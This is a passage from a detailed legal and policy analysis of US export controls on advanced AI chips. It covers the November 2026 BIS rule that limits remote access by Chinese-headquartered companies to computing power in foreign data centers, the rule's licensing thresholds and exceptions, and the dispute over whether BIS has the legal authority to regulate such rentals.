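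The second document was meant to help sellers detect diversion. It lists 11 warning signs, or "red flags," and seven steps for checking a customer. These cover, among other things, who owns the company, whether the delivery address is a private home, and whether the data center can run the equipment. According to National Law Review, BIS also told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. That much power can run about 7,000 H100s, and the average project approved in Malaysia has, on paper, about 20 times that capacity.

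These checks mainly established that the chips would reach the data center and stay there. A seller could complete all seven steps, confirm that the buyer was a real Malaysian operator with a real data center, and ship the servers. If the operator then rented them to a Chinese internet company for commercial work, the guidance gave BIS no clear grounds to object.

### Remote users on the license form

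When BIS relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China in January 2026, it also began asking license applicants about remote access. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read and write data) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, but the B200 does not because its TPP is 36,000.

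The applicant must supply "a list of remote end users" who are in China or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The same applies to seven other places, including Russia, Iran and Macau. The buyer must screen its customers, and manage and limit the computing services it sells them, whether for training models or running them. Under the 2009 opinion, BIS could not demand these measures of a company just because it provided cloud services, but could make them a condition of selling the hardware. It had set a similar condition on some computers, which citizens of Cuba and Iran were not allowed to use.

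The relaxation applied only to chips that went directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. For a Chinese-owned company in a third country, BIS kept the presumption of denial. This produced an odd result for a company like ByteDance, which could be in one of three positions with the same H200:

| What the Chinese company wants | How BIS treated it from January 2026 |
|---|---|
| To import H200s into its data center in China | License required, with case-by-case review |
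| To import H200s into its own data center in Malaysia | License required, with a presumption of denial |
| To rent H200s from a Malaysian-owned operator | No express license requirement for the rental |

The US treated Chinese-owned data centers abroad most strictly and rented ones most leniently. When companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba applied to own H200s in Southeast Asia, BIS returned their applications without acting on them, so they had good reason to rent there instead.

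### The May 2026 guidance

By spring 2026, companies were asking whether the headquarters test was still in force. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, traces the doubt to how BIS drafted the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2025, BIS moved the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce what was new in the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter could conclude that the older test had lapsed too, because it was now part of the same provision. On that reading, a seller could ship Blackwell servers to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary without a license.

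BIS rejected that reading on May 31 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It wrote that a seller needs a license to supply covered companies "even if the entities themselves are located outside" China and the other listed countries. This requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. In June, BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement also covers servers and other products that contain the chips. Otherwise, a seller might have argued that it could supply the chips without a license by selling them inside servers.

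Nobody outside the companies and BIS knows how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries abroad during the year of confusion. BIS pointed readers to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, under which companies report their own possible violations. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026), another law firm's note, says this may signal stricter enforcement and suggests that exporters review their recent sales.

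BIS was more lenient with companies that already had the chips. "Bona fide operators of data centers" whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips "until further notice from BIS." This avoided a sudden shutdown of data centers that were already serving customers. The guidance did not define a bona fide operator or mention remote access or renting. An operator that rented its GPUs to Chinese customers could interpret "use" to include renting, but could not be certain that BIS agreed.

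### The law on November 15, 2026

On November 15, BIS announced the rule that would take effect four days later. At that point, a seller broke US law if it knowingly supplied controlled chips to a covered company without a license, whether the delivery address was in Shanghai, Singapore or Johor. Using a Malaysian company as a front did not remove the license requirement, which depended on where the seller knew the chips were going. US persons also needed a license to rent out computing power if they knew it would help a customer make biological weapons.

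Ordinary renting was legal. A Malaysian-owned operator that had bought chips for its general business could rent some of them to a company in Beijing that was building a chatbot. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by US trade lawyers, concludes from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that US controls did not stop data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. A&O Shearman also says that Chinese companies could rent capacity in this way. Selling the chips to the operator was less straightforward, because the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations and the supplier relied on BIS's promise not to enforce it.

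Officials in Washington also acted as if the law did not cover renting. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026). Lawler (2026) offered the text again in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to another bill, proposing to define remote access in the statute that gives BIS its powers. BIS had supported the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), apparently because it thought it needed new authority. In its press release for the November rule, BIS (2026) spoke of "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with controls on physical shipment, which implies that the two had differed.

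WilmerHale nevertheless calls the old law on indirect access "less settled" than the law on direct sales, and the doubt was greatest for data centers built around one Chinese customer. Suppose a server maker sold 36,000 B200s to a Malaysian operator, knowing that ByteDance had already contracted to use all of them. Malaysia was the destination, the operator was the buyer, and ByteDance never took possession. Yet the operator might not have ordered the chips without ByteDance's contract, so it is natural to say they were "for" ByteDance. US officials and Nvidia considered the actual Aolani contract lawful, which is good evidence of how BIS applied the 2023 rule at the time. But the rule's text is ambiguous on this point, and BIS now says the rule always covered data centers that mainly serve covered companies.

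A lease could also come close to a sale. An operator might rent specific servers to one Chinese company for five years, which could be most of their useful life, and let the company's staff manage them. The company would then have nearly everything an owner has, but not title or the right to move the machines. The 2009 opinion concerned customers who shared a changing pool of computers and whose work the provider could not see. BIS had never said publicly how much control a customer could take over specific machines before a rental became a transfer.

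## What does the November 2026 US rule require?

The November 2026 rule limits the computing power that a foreign data center may provide to covered companies, so BIS no longer has to decide when a rental becomes a transfer of the machines. Above that limit, anyone supplying the data center with controlled chips needs an end-use license. This requirement applies in every foreign country. Controlled chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries also need a separate destination license, whatever the buyer does with them, so a server sent to Johor may need both licenses.

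The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens controls on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The foundry provisions target chips that Chinese firms design themselves, so they have little to do with renting chips. Following a presidential order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of AI, but this does not change which chips the rule covers.

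### Which transactions need the end-use license

The requirement is in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. According to National Law Review, a person who exports, re-exports or transfers a controlled chip needs a license if they know it is going to a data center where covered companies have, or will have, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Counting future access matters for new data centers, whose operators may have signed contracts with customers before the buildings are in use.

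The section covers AI chips, the servers that contain them, and associated software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers products that BIS lists under other headings, such as encryption equipment, if they contain a controlled chip. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip.

The requirement applies in the same way to data centers in Malaysia and in US allies such as Japan and Norway, where Tencent and ByteDance have rented chips. The section does not cover US data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies, because installing a chip in the United States is not an export, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country.

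The rule covers the same companies as the 2023 rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note, lists 24 embargoed countries besides Macau, two more than National Law Review counts. The list includes Cambodia, so a Cambodian company that rents chips in Thailand is also covered.

The rule can also apply to servers built outside the US. According to Holland & Knight, a re-exporter cannot use the EAR's allowance for foreign-made goods with a small share of US parts if the server contains controlled US chips and the re-exporter has reason to know, at any point in the chain, that someone will put it to the restricted use.

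Two further provisions determine how much computing power BIS counts. The first adds together the capacity of "linked data centers," which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as one, even if their only link is digital. For example, an operator might rent a Chinese company 200 B200s in Johor and another 200 in Batam. Each site's 7.2 million TPP is under the limit, but if the operator runs them as one pool, their combined 14.4 million TPP exceeds it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves covered companies from the rest.

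The second provision concerns intermediaries. BIS counts access "to or for" a covered company, so chips that a Singapore reseller passes on to a Beijing customer still count. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble, BIS's explanation at the front of the rule, extends this to a customer outside the listed countries that trains models for a covered company, takes part in that training, or provides models to one.

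That last case could reach ordinary businesses. For example, a Singapore-owned startup might train a translation model on 1,000 H100s in Johor and sell it to customers across Asia, including a bank in Shanghai. The startup would then have provided a model to a covered company, even though the bank never used the chips. It is unclear how much of the startup's computing power a seller should count as being "for" the bank. All 1,000 chips would exceed the limit, but the share matching the bank's part of the startup's sales probably would not.

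It is also unclear whether an operator should judge each covered customer separately or add them all up. In the preamble, BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in the next. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a data center, which suggests a single total. Katten advises clients to track computing power for each customer group. A cautious operator would add all covered customers together, because five unrelated Chinese customers renting 100 B200s each would be well under the limit if counted separately but 50 percent over it if combined.

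### How much hardware is 12 million TPP?

The limit is low compared with the deals that reporters have uncovered. The H100's TPP is twice the trillions of multiply-and-add steps it performs per second, times the 16 bits of each number, or 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. The total is 11,984,824 for 757 H100s and 12,000,656 for 758, which is just over the limit.

National Law Review converted the limit into equivalent hardware, which BIS did not do. The power estimates in the table are approximate, based on typical ratings for complete servers plus about a tenth for cooling.

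| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.1 megawatts |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 0.7 megawatts |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 0.4 megawatts |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 | 0.7 megawatts |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 | 0.6 megawatts |

Five racks fit in a large room. The strongest models take thousands of chips to train, so a customer just above the limit could not train one in a reasonable time, but it could train a smaller model or run a finished one for many users. BIS says it wants to control computing power at a level useful for "training or running" advanced models, and running them takes much less hardware than training them.

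The known contracts are far above the limit. Tencent's 15,000 B200s at a Japanese provider total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the limit. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia total about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the limit. Even the four engineers from Beijing who rented about 300 servers in Malaysia in 2025 would have exceeded it, with 38 million TPP if each server held eight H100s.

TPP measures peak capacity, so it does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A company that rents 1,000 H100s has access to 15.8 million TPP whether it rents them for a weekend or for five years, though BIS would presumably care more about the five-year rental.

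A data center at the 10-megawatt warning level in BIS's May 2025 guidance would provide around 113 million TPP if filled with H100s, more than nine times the new limit. The warning level applies to the whole building, while the new limit counts only the computing power that covered companies get from it. A seller who still uses 10 megawatts as a guide will miss many smaller sites that could exceed the limit. A 5-megawatt data center could provide more than four times the limit to Chinese customers. A 200-megawatt campus in Johor, however, can stay under the limit if it rents no more than about half a percent of its capacity to covered companies.

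The limit is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that a customer could have imported each year without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule. WilmerHale therefore expects more companies to reach the new limit. The comparison is loose, because the old allowance counted shipments to one customer and the new limit counts access. Since BIS fixed the limit in TPP, the number of chips it allows will fall as chips improve. Passing the limit takes 758 H100-generation chips or 223 B300-generation chips.

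### What a seller must find out

Under a note to section 744.24, BIS now expects chip and server makers to learn who uses their products, though most never deal with those users. A seller that wants to show it did not know of covered customers must obtain information about the foreign data center's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. A server maker in Taiwan that sells to an operator in Japan therefore has to collect evidence about the operator's tenants.

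The checks must establish whether anyone located or headquartered in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to National Law Review, BIS says in the preamble that it wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs."

These questions go further than the license requirement, which depends on headquarters. If the founders of a Beijing AI company move its head office to Singapore but still control it from Beijing, a seller has to find out about their control, but it is less clear whether the seller needs a license. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering any company that people or entities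 in the listed countries own or control. BIS mentions only headquarters in its summary of the requirement. A seller that relies on the narrower reading takes a risk it could avoid by applying for a license.

If a data center declines or is unable to provide enough information, BIS now presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must resolve the doubt before shipping or get a license. BIS's May 2025 guidance had already treated it as a warning sign if a cloud provider "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. Sellers who saw this sign were supposed to investigate, but ordinary renting to Chinese firms was legal, so the answer often made little difference.

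The presumption applies whatever the reason for the operator's silence, even an innocent one. The operator may have promised its customers confidentiality, or it may sell through a reseller that won't name its own clients. The seller could perhaps get the missing facts from another source, such as ownership records or an auditor the operator trusts.

Katten's advice to operators suggests how the industry will try to deal with this. The firm recommends contracts that forbid resale and use by companies from the listed countries, and that let the operator audit a customer, suspend its service and end the contract. It also recommends getting written statements from customers about what they will use the chips for, including model training, and tells lenders to add export control checks when they finance data centers. Such terms give a seller a record of its precautions, but they don't show that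 a customer is telling the truth.

A seller that ships without a license must also notify the buyer in writing that the buyer will need BIS's permission if it later uses the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to covered companies. The seller must also refer the buyer to BIS's guidance on knowing one's customers. After such a notice, an operator in Norway would find it hard to argue that it did not know about the US rule. In Malaysia, most buyers without a US parent now need a destination license, so BIS can write similar terms into the license.

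The rule also allows BIS to require a license regardless of what a seller knew. BIS can inform a company, individually or through a published amendment, that it needs a license to send specified items to certain people or places because the risk of the restricted use is too high. A company that receives such a notice cannot rely on its own customer checks.

### What a data center operator must do

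An operator's customers change, so a check at the time of sale soon goes out of date. BIS therefore treats a change in how an operator uses its chips as a new transaction. A change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" is an in-country transfer and requires authorization, according to a BIS statement quoted by WilmerHale.

Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 1,000 B200s in 2025 for local banks. If a bank leaves in January 2027 and the operator wants to rent 400 of the chips to a game company in Beijing, it must first get a license, because it would be providing 14.4 million TPP to a covered company. This is true even if another company imported the chips or the operator never dealt with Nvidia. If it rented out only 300 chips, or 10.8 million TPP, it would not need an end-use license for the rental, at least until another covered customer took it over the limit.

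The duty falls on whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or another party. If a landlord provides only space and power and the tenant owns the servers and sells access to them, the tenant seems to be the natural applicant. In the arrangements described in press reports, one company often owns the chips and another runs them, so the two will have to specify in their contract which one submits the application.

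The operator may also cross the limit without signing a new contract. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore company that already rents 2,000 H100s, the customer's ultimate parent moves to China, and the operator is then providing nearly 32 million TPP to a covered company. An operator that checks ownership only when it opens an account would not notice the change.

No license exceptions apply, so every transaction above the limit needs an application unless BIS provides otherwise. National Law Review reports that BIS will review the applications case by case. Its stricter policy on direct sales has not changed, according to Katten. An application for ByteDance to own B200s in Johor would therefore face a presumption of denial, while an application for a Malaysian company to own them and rent them to ByteDance would be reviewed case by case. BIS also treated owning and renting differently before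 the rule, but the difference is now smaller.

### The exception for recommender systems

ByteDance could continue some of its renting without an end-use license, because the requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems." Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes these as systems that mostly filter and suggest products or content based on past purchases, searches and demographics. TikTok's feed is an obvious example. BIS made the exception because, it says, the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses.

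According to Holland & Knight, the exception covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content to users based on their behavior, their past transactions or the features of the items. Systems that generate text, images, video, software or other new material do not qualify. The exception also requires a report to BIS, which Katten says must identify the customer and state the aggregate TPP provided and the checks performed.

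ByteDance probably has the most to gain from the exception, because ranking videos for a very large audience takes a lot of computing power. But the language-model training that the Carnegie Endowment says the company does in Southeast Asia cannot qualify, so the exception's value depends on whether the two kinds of work can be separated.

The available summaries of the exception can be read in two ways. WilmerHale writes that it applies when "the data center provides computing power only for" a recommender system. On a strict reading, one chatbot project in the building would disqualify everything else there. Holland & Knight applies the word "exclusively" to the computing power that the operator provides, which might allow ByteDance to run its recommender work in one cluster under the exception and its language models in another. If ByteDance used 10,000 of its 36,000 B200s for recommendations,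 someone would need to get a license for all 36,000 under the strict reading, or for the remaining 26,000 under the looser one, which is still 78 times the limit.

BIS would also have trouble checking how chips are used. The same chips can rank videos and train language models, and a cloud operator often cannot see what a job does. Companies also increasingly build ranking systems with the methods used for language models, and one system may both rank an app's videos and write their captions. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) interprets the exception as excluding any system that incorporates a generative model. If BIS agrees, the exception may cover less of ByteDance's work every year.

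Katten also found that one part of the rule's preamble contradicts the exception. There, BIS states that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but need a license after that, whereas the exception has no time limit. The firm advises anyone who plans to rely on the exception to confirm first that it is available.

### The license for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries

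Under the second license requirement, in section 742.6 of the EAR, a company needs a license to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries, whatever their use. A Malaysian university that wants a few H100s for cancer research needs a license, even if it has no foreign users. So does a company in Singapore that resells a server to another company in Singapore.

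BIS chose these countries because it sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent there will reach prohibited users. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Holland & Knight describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which exempts transactions involving only entities approved in advance.

BIS also reviews these applications case by case. It considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the importing country's export controls work, and how closely that country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. An importer's chances therefore depend partly on its government. A Malaysian company with spotless records could wait longer or be refused because BIS has doubts about Malaysian customs. BIS also says it may take measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

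A destination license is not required if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the goods) or the end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The supplier must, however, report the transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its export classification and TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports will give BIS a monthly count, which it did not have before, of many of the chips that US cloud companies install in Johor.

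The exclusion removes only the destination license requirement. As WilmerHale points out, the end-use control has no exception for data centers that US companies operate. Oracle could bring chips to Batam without a destination license, but it would need an end-use license to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Tencent. The table shows how the two requirements combine for some typical transactions after November 19, 2026. Each Chinese customer in the table rents 1,000 B200s, or 36 million TPP, for work other than recommendations.

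| Transaction | End-use license | Destination license |
|---|---|---|
| A US cloud company sends B200s to its site in Johor and has no covered customers | No | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
| The same company sends them in order to rent 1,000 to Tencent | Yes | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
| A Malaysian-owned operator imports B200s and has no covered customers | No | Yes |
| The same operator imports them in order to rent 1,000 to Tencent | Yes | Yes |
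| A Japanese operator imports B200s to Osaka in order to rent 1,000 to Tencent | Yes | No |
| A Malaysian-owned operator starts renting Tencent 1,000 B200s that it already has | Yes, and the operator applies | Possibly |

The last entry is uncertain because BIS calls such a change of use an in-country transfer, and the destination license covers transfers within Malaysia. On a literal reading, the operator would need both licenses, but BIS might well handle them in one application.

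A Malaysian operator now needs permission to buy more chips, while a US operator in the same industrial park with the same chips and customers does not. This gives US cloud companies an advantage in the region and Malaysian operators a reason to complain to their own government.

### When each part takes effect

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day BIS published it in the Federal Register. A 90-day delay applies only to data centers that were already providing the restricted level of computing power to covered companies before publication, though some news reports wrongly said it covered the whole rule. A seller that ships B200s to Malaysia in December 2026 therefore needs a license, as does an operator that takes on a large new Chinese customer.

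| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 15, 2026 | BIS announces the rule |
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| December 1, 2026 | First monthly reports due, for shipments in late November |
| December 19, 2026 | Last day to complete certain shipments that were already on their way on November 19 |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Existing services need a license to continue |

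BIS made this an interim final rule, so it is binding while the public comments on it, and BIS may revise it afterwards. Most law firms give January 19 as the last day for comments. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives January 18, exactly 60 days after publication, but that day is a federal holiday, which probably explains the difference. BIS has also posted answers to common questions on its website, along with instructions for the reports that the exclusions require. It warns that the instructions may change.

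According to BIS, an operator must "obtain" a license within the 90-day grace period for existing services, so an application still pending on February 17 is not enough. The period also covers only what the operator was already doing. For example, if a company in Johor was renting 10,000 B200s to a Chinese customer in October, it may continue until February while it seeks a license. If it orders another 2,000 chips for the same customer in December, the supplier needs licenses before shipping them.

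The stated consequence for an operator that misses the deadline is that it will "face future export restrictions." BIS could presumably refuse it new chips, which would hurt a company that plans to expand more than one whose data center is full. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition in the EAR the operator would break by continuing to serve the same customer on chips that arrived before the rule existed.

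## Does the United States have the authority to regulate computing services abroad?

BIS can clearly restrict new shipments of chips to a data center that serves Chinese customers. Its power over chips already installed abroad is easier to challenge, especially if the operator is only continuing an existing rental. The dispute is over the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which BIS now writes the EAR. Congress gave BIS control over items in that act and did not mention cloud computing. BIS therefore argues that it is regulating what happens to the chip, and that the rental matters only because it changes the chip's use. WilmerHale still thinks the rule appears to expand BIS's authority, because it covers a service that non-US companies provide, and finds it unclear whether ECRA supports every part of the rule.

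### How BIS gets from a chip to a rental

ECRA directs the president, who acts through BIS, to control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. Its definition of an in-country transfer covers a change in an item's end use or end user, even if the item does not move. BIS may also require licenses for particular end uses, as it has long done for weapons programs. In November it added a new end use, supplying covered companies with more than 12 million TPP.

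If a Johor operator wants to switch 400 B200s from serving Malaysian banks to serving a company in Beijing, BIS's theory is that the switch is an in-country transfer of the chips and requires a license. BIS does not have to claim that the operator exported anything to Beijing, so it can keep the reasoning of its 2009 opinion that a cloud provider ships nothing to its customers. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls," while Legal 500 concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its earlier position without entirely overturning it.

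The case for US authority is strongest when a server maker ships new hardware. The shipment is an export or re-export, and BIS has long been able to ask what the buyer will do with the goods. A seller that knows Tencent will use the servers is in much the same legal position as one that knows a machine tool will go to a missile factory.

The term "end use" is harder to apply to the Johor operator because it could mean two things. If it means selling computing time, the end use stays the same when a Beijing company replaces a bank as the customer. BIS needs the end use to include the customer's identity. There is some precedent for this, since the EAR already restrict "military end uses" in certain countries, and those depend partly on whom the work is for. But ECRA lists end users separately, and a court might ask why BIS did not simply call the Beijing company the new end user. Doing so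 would cause BIS more trouble, because every new customer of a cloud service that runs on US hardware would then be a new end user, and signing one up could be an in-country transfer.

A critic could also point to another part of ECRA that lets BIS control what people do even when no item moves. That power covers only US persons, and only listed subjects such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and foreign military intelligence. Congress evidently knew how to regulate services, but it did not extend this power to a Malaysian company renting computers for a chatbot. BIS would presumably reply that it is using its power over items, which does cover foreigners.

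The theory also explains why the rule does not cover data centers in the United States, where installing a chip is neither an export nor an in-country transfer. If BIS had direct authority over remote access, it would have no legal reason to exclude them.

The theory is weakest when applied to an operator that was already serving a covered company before November 19. The operator's chips, customer and use stay the same, so it is hard to identify a transfer. BIS still requires a license by February 17, 2027, but the penalty it names for missing that deadline applies to later shipments, where its authority is solid.

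BIS may have another way to reach these operators. The EAR prohibit anyone from using or servicing an item that they know was exported in violation of the rules. If the chips were sold without a required license, an operator that knew this could break the law just by keeping the machines running. The reach of this rule therefore depends largely on which past sales were illegal, and BIS has taken a broad view of that.

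### The Remote Access Security Act

According to WilmerHale, BIS had pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it express authority over remote access. This is the hardest fact to reconcile with the agency's current position.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would amend the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to add remote access to the matters that the president must control, alongside the movement of items and the activities of US persons. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item over a network, from a location other than the item's, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. Both the user and the provider could face penalties. The definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access, though the bill would not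 lower the standard of proof for crimes. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to the legal alert *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), its sponsor, Michael Lawler, said that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items." Bill Huizenga, another Republican, argued for changing this, saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." A third supporter, Michael Baumgartner, said the bill would allow the Commerce Department to require a license when a Chinese firm wants time on a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center, a case much like the Johor rentals.

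The Senate received the bill the next day and referred it to its banking committee, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. In *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that the bill was unlikely to get its own floor time but might pass by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. As of November 18, it had not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

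How much this weakens BIS's claim to authority depends on what the bill would have added. It would have covered far more than the November rule, including online software, data centers in the United States, and foreign users from any country, if the Secretary found a serious risk. BIS could have wanted those powers while believing ECRA already let it control a change in how someone uses a chip in Malaysia. Agencies also support bills that would settle a doubtful point in their favor. Courts generally give little weight to what members of a later Congress think an earlier statute means.

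The debate contains some support for BIS. Gabe Amo, who spoke for the Democrats, said that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, a weaker claim than Lawler's. He also credited the AI Diffusion Rule with taking steps to prevent remote access. BIS issued that rule in January 2025 under ECRA as it stood, so it evidently believed that it could limit such access at least indirectly, by licensing the hardware and the export of finished models.

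It is also unclear whose legal opinion the November rule reflects. In its press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Agencies rarely say that other parts of government wrote their rules. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. BIS's lawyers may therefore still hold the view that led the agency to support the bill.

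### Were large rentals illegal all along?

BIS claimed in the November rule that some rentals had already required a license under the October 2023 rule, which restricts sales of controlled chips "for" a covered company. According to WilmerHale, BIS now states that these include sales to a data center where such a company is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user." Whoever exported, re-exported or transferred the chips needed the license, if they knew of the arrangement.

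This 50 percent test applies alongside the limit of 12 million TPP, and the two produce different results. The table covers an operator that buys B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, to rent some or all of them to one company in Beijing for work other than recommendations.

| Chips bought | Chips rented to the Beijing company | TPP rented | Share of total | License needed under the 2023 rule, as BIS reads it | License needed under the 12 million limit |
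|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 10.8 million | 100% | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 300 | 10.8 million | 30% | No | No |
| 1,000 | 400 | 14.4 million | 40% | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 600 | 21.6 million | 60% | Yes | Yes |

If a small operator buys 300 chips and has only one customer, its supplier needs a license, even though the purchase is below the volume that BIS now treats as significant. A very large campus could rent 20 times as many chips to the same company without that company's share coming near 50 percent.

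The result also depends on what counts as the data center. If the 300 chips are in a rented hall in a building that holds 30,000, the Beijing company uses 100 percent of the operator's computing power and 1 percent of the building's. WilmerHale's summary refers to "the" primary user, which suggests that BIS looks at one company at a time. In that case, five unrelated Chinese customers with 15 percent each would not meet the test, even though together they use three quarters of the chips.

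It is also unclear how BIS would review an application for such a sale. If BIS treats a majority user like a Chinese owner, it would presume denial, and an operator that depends on a single Chinese tenant would not benefit from the case-by-case review under the new limit. The known deals with ByteDance and Tencent are large enough to raise this problem.

Lawyers at the firm Sheppard, writing in National Law Review, call BIS's position retroactive. They point out that the 2023 rule did not expressly state that "for an entity" included delivering computing power to it, and that renting computing power appeared to be lawful, "at least as it was enforced." Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about earlier data centers as "significant but contestable."

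BIS presents the 50 percent test as an explanation of what the 2023 rule always meant, so formally it has not changed the law for past sales. For a server maker, though, the effect is much the same as if it had. A company that sold to a Malaysian operator in 2024 could not have found a 50 percent line in the words "for an entity," or in BIS's answer to a commenter in October 2023 that it was still considering how to deal with remote users. US officials later regarded ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani as lawful. Even Jones Day, writing after the rule took effect, describes remote access as a gap that BIS has now addressed, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney says the older rules "arguably did not prevent" it.

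BIS can argue that an operator that orders chips only to fill one Chinese tenant's contract is, in ordinary English, buying them "for" that tenant. Calling the November control new need not contradict this reading, because the new limit covers many rentals below 50 percent. The reading is plausible for a data center built around one tenant, but much less so when a tenant rents 51 percent of the chips and nearly half serve other customers.

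### What BIS's call for disclosure means

BIS adds that companies that violated the older requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure." Because the wording is disputed, every supplier that sold to a data center with a dominant Chinese customer has to decide whether to disclose.

According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, BIS's 2023 policy almost never requires companies to disclose possible violations, but a timely and complete disclosure can greatly reduce a civil penalty. The law firm Hunton (2023) writes that BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant possible violation as an aggravating factor. Before November, a server maker could say that it did not know its sales were a problem. Now that BIS has published its interpretation, a company that reviews its records, finds such a sale and does not report it has made a decision that BIS may hold against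 it.

A company that does disclose gives BIS evidence for a case the company might otherwise never face. It can say that it disagrees with BIS's reading, but it still has to name the buyer, the chips and the remote users. Hunton adds that a company can earn credit in a later case against it by reporting someone else's possible violation, so a chip maker has a reason to report a server maker, and a server maker has a reason to report an operator. Even if BIS never punishes anyone for these sales, it could learn from the reports which data centers mainly serve Chinese companies, something outside analysts have had to infer from satellite images and leaks.

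### How the dispute could reach a decision

Companies can submit objections to BIS until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster recommends commenting on the 12 million limit and on how BIS adds up linked sites, and BIS may revise either. It is less clear that comments can change the 50 percent test, because BIS invited comments on "the revisions and additions in this rule" and maintains that the test is neither a revision nor an addition.

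Companies can normally ask a federal court to set aside a regulation under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make rules, but ECRA exempts BIS from most of that law, including its provisions on court review. A company could still challenge the rule by arguing that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but such a case is much harder to win. In 2022, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Entity List designation of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had listed over alleged forced labor. The company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights abuses, but the court found that it had not shown a clear violation of the statute. Under that test, BIS's reading of "end use" only has to be arguable.

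The companies with the best reasons to sue also have reasons not to. A Malaysian operator that needs a license by February would be suing BIS, the agency that decides its application, and server makers depend on BIS for sales worldwide.

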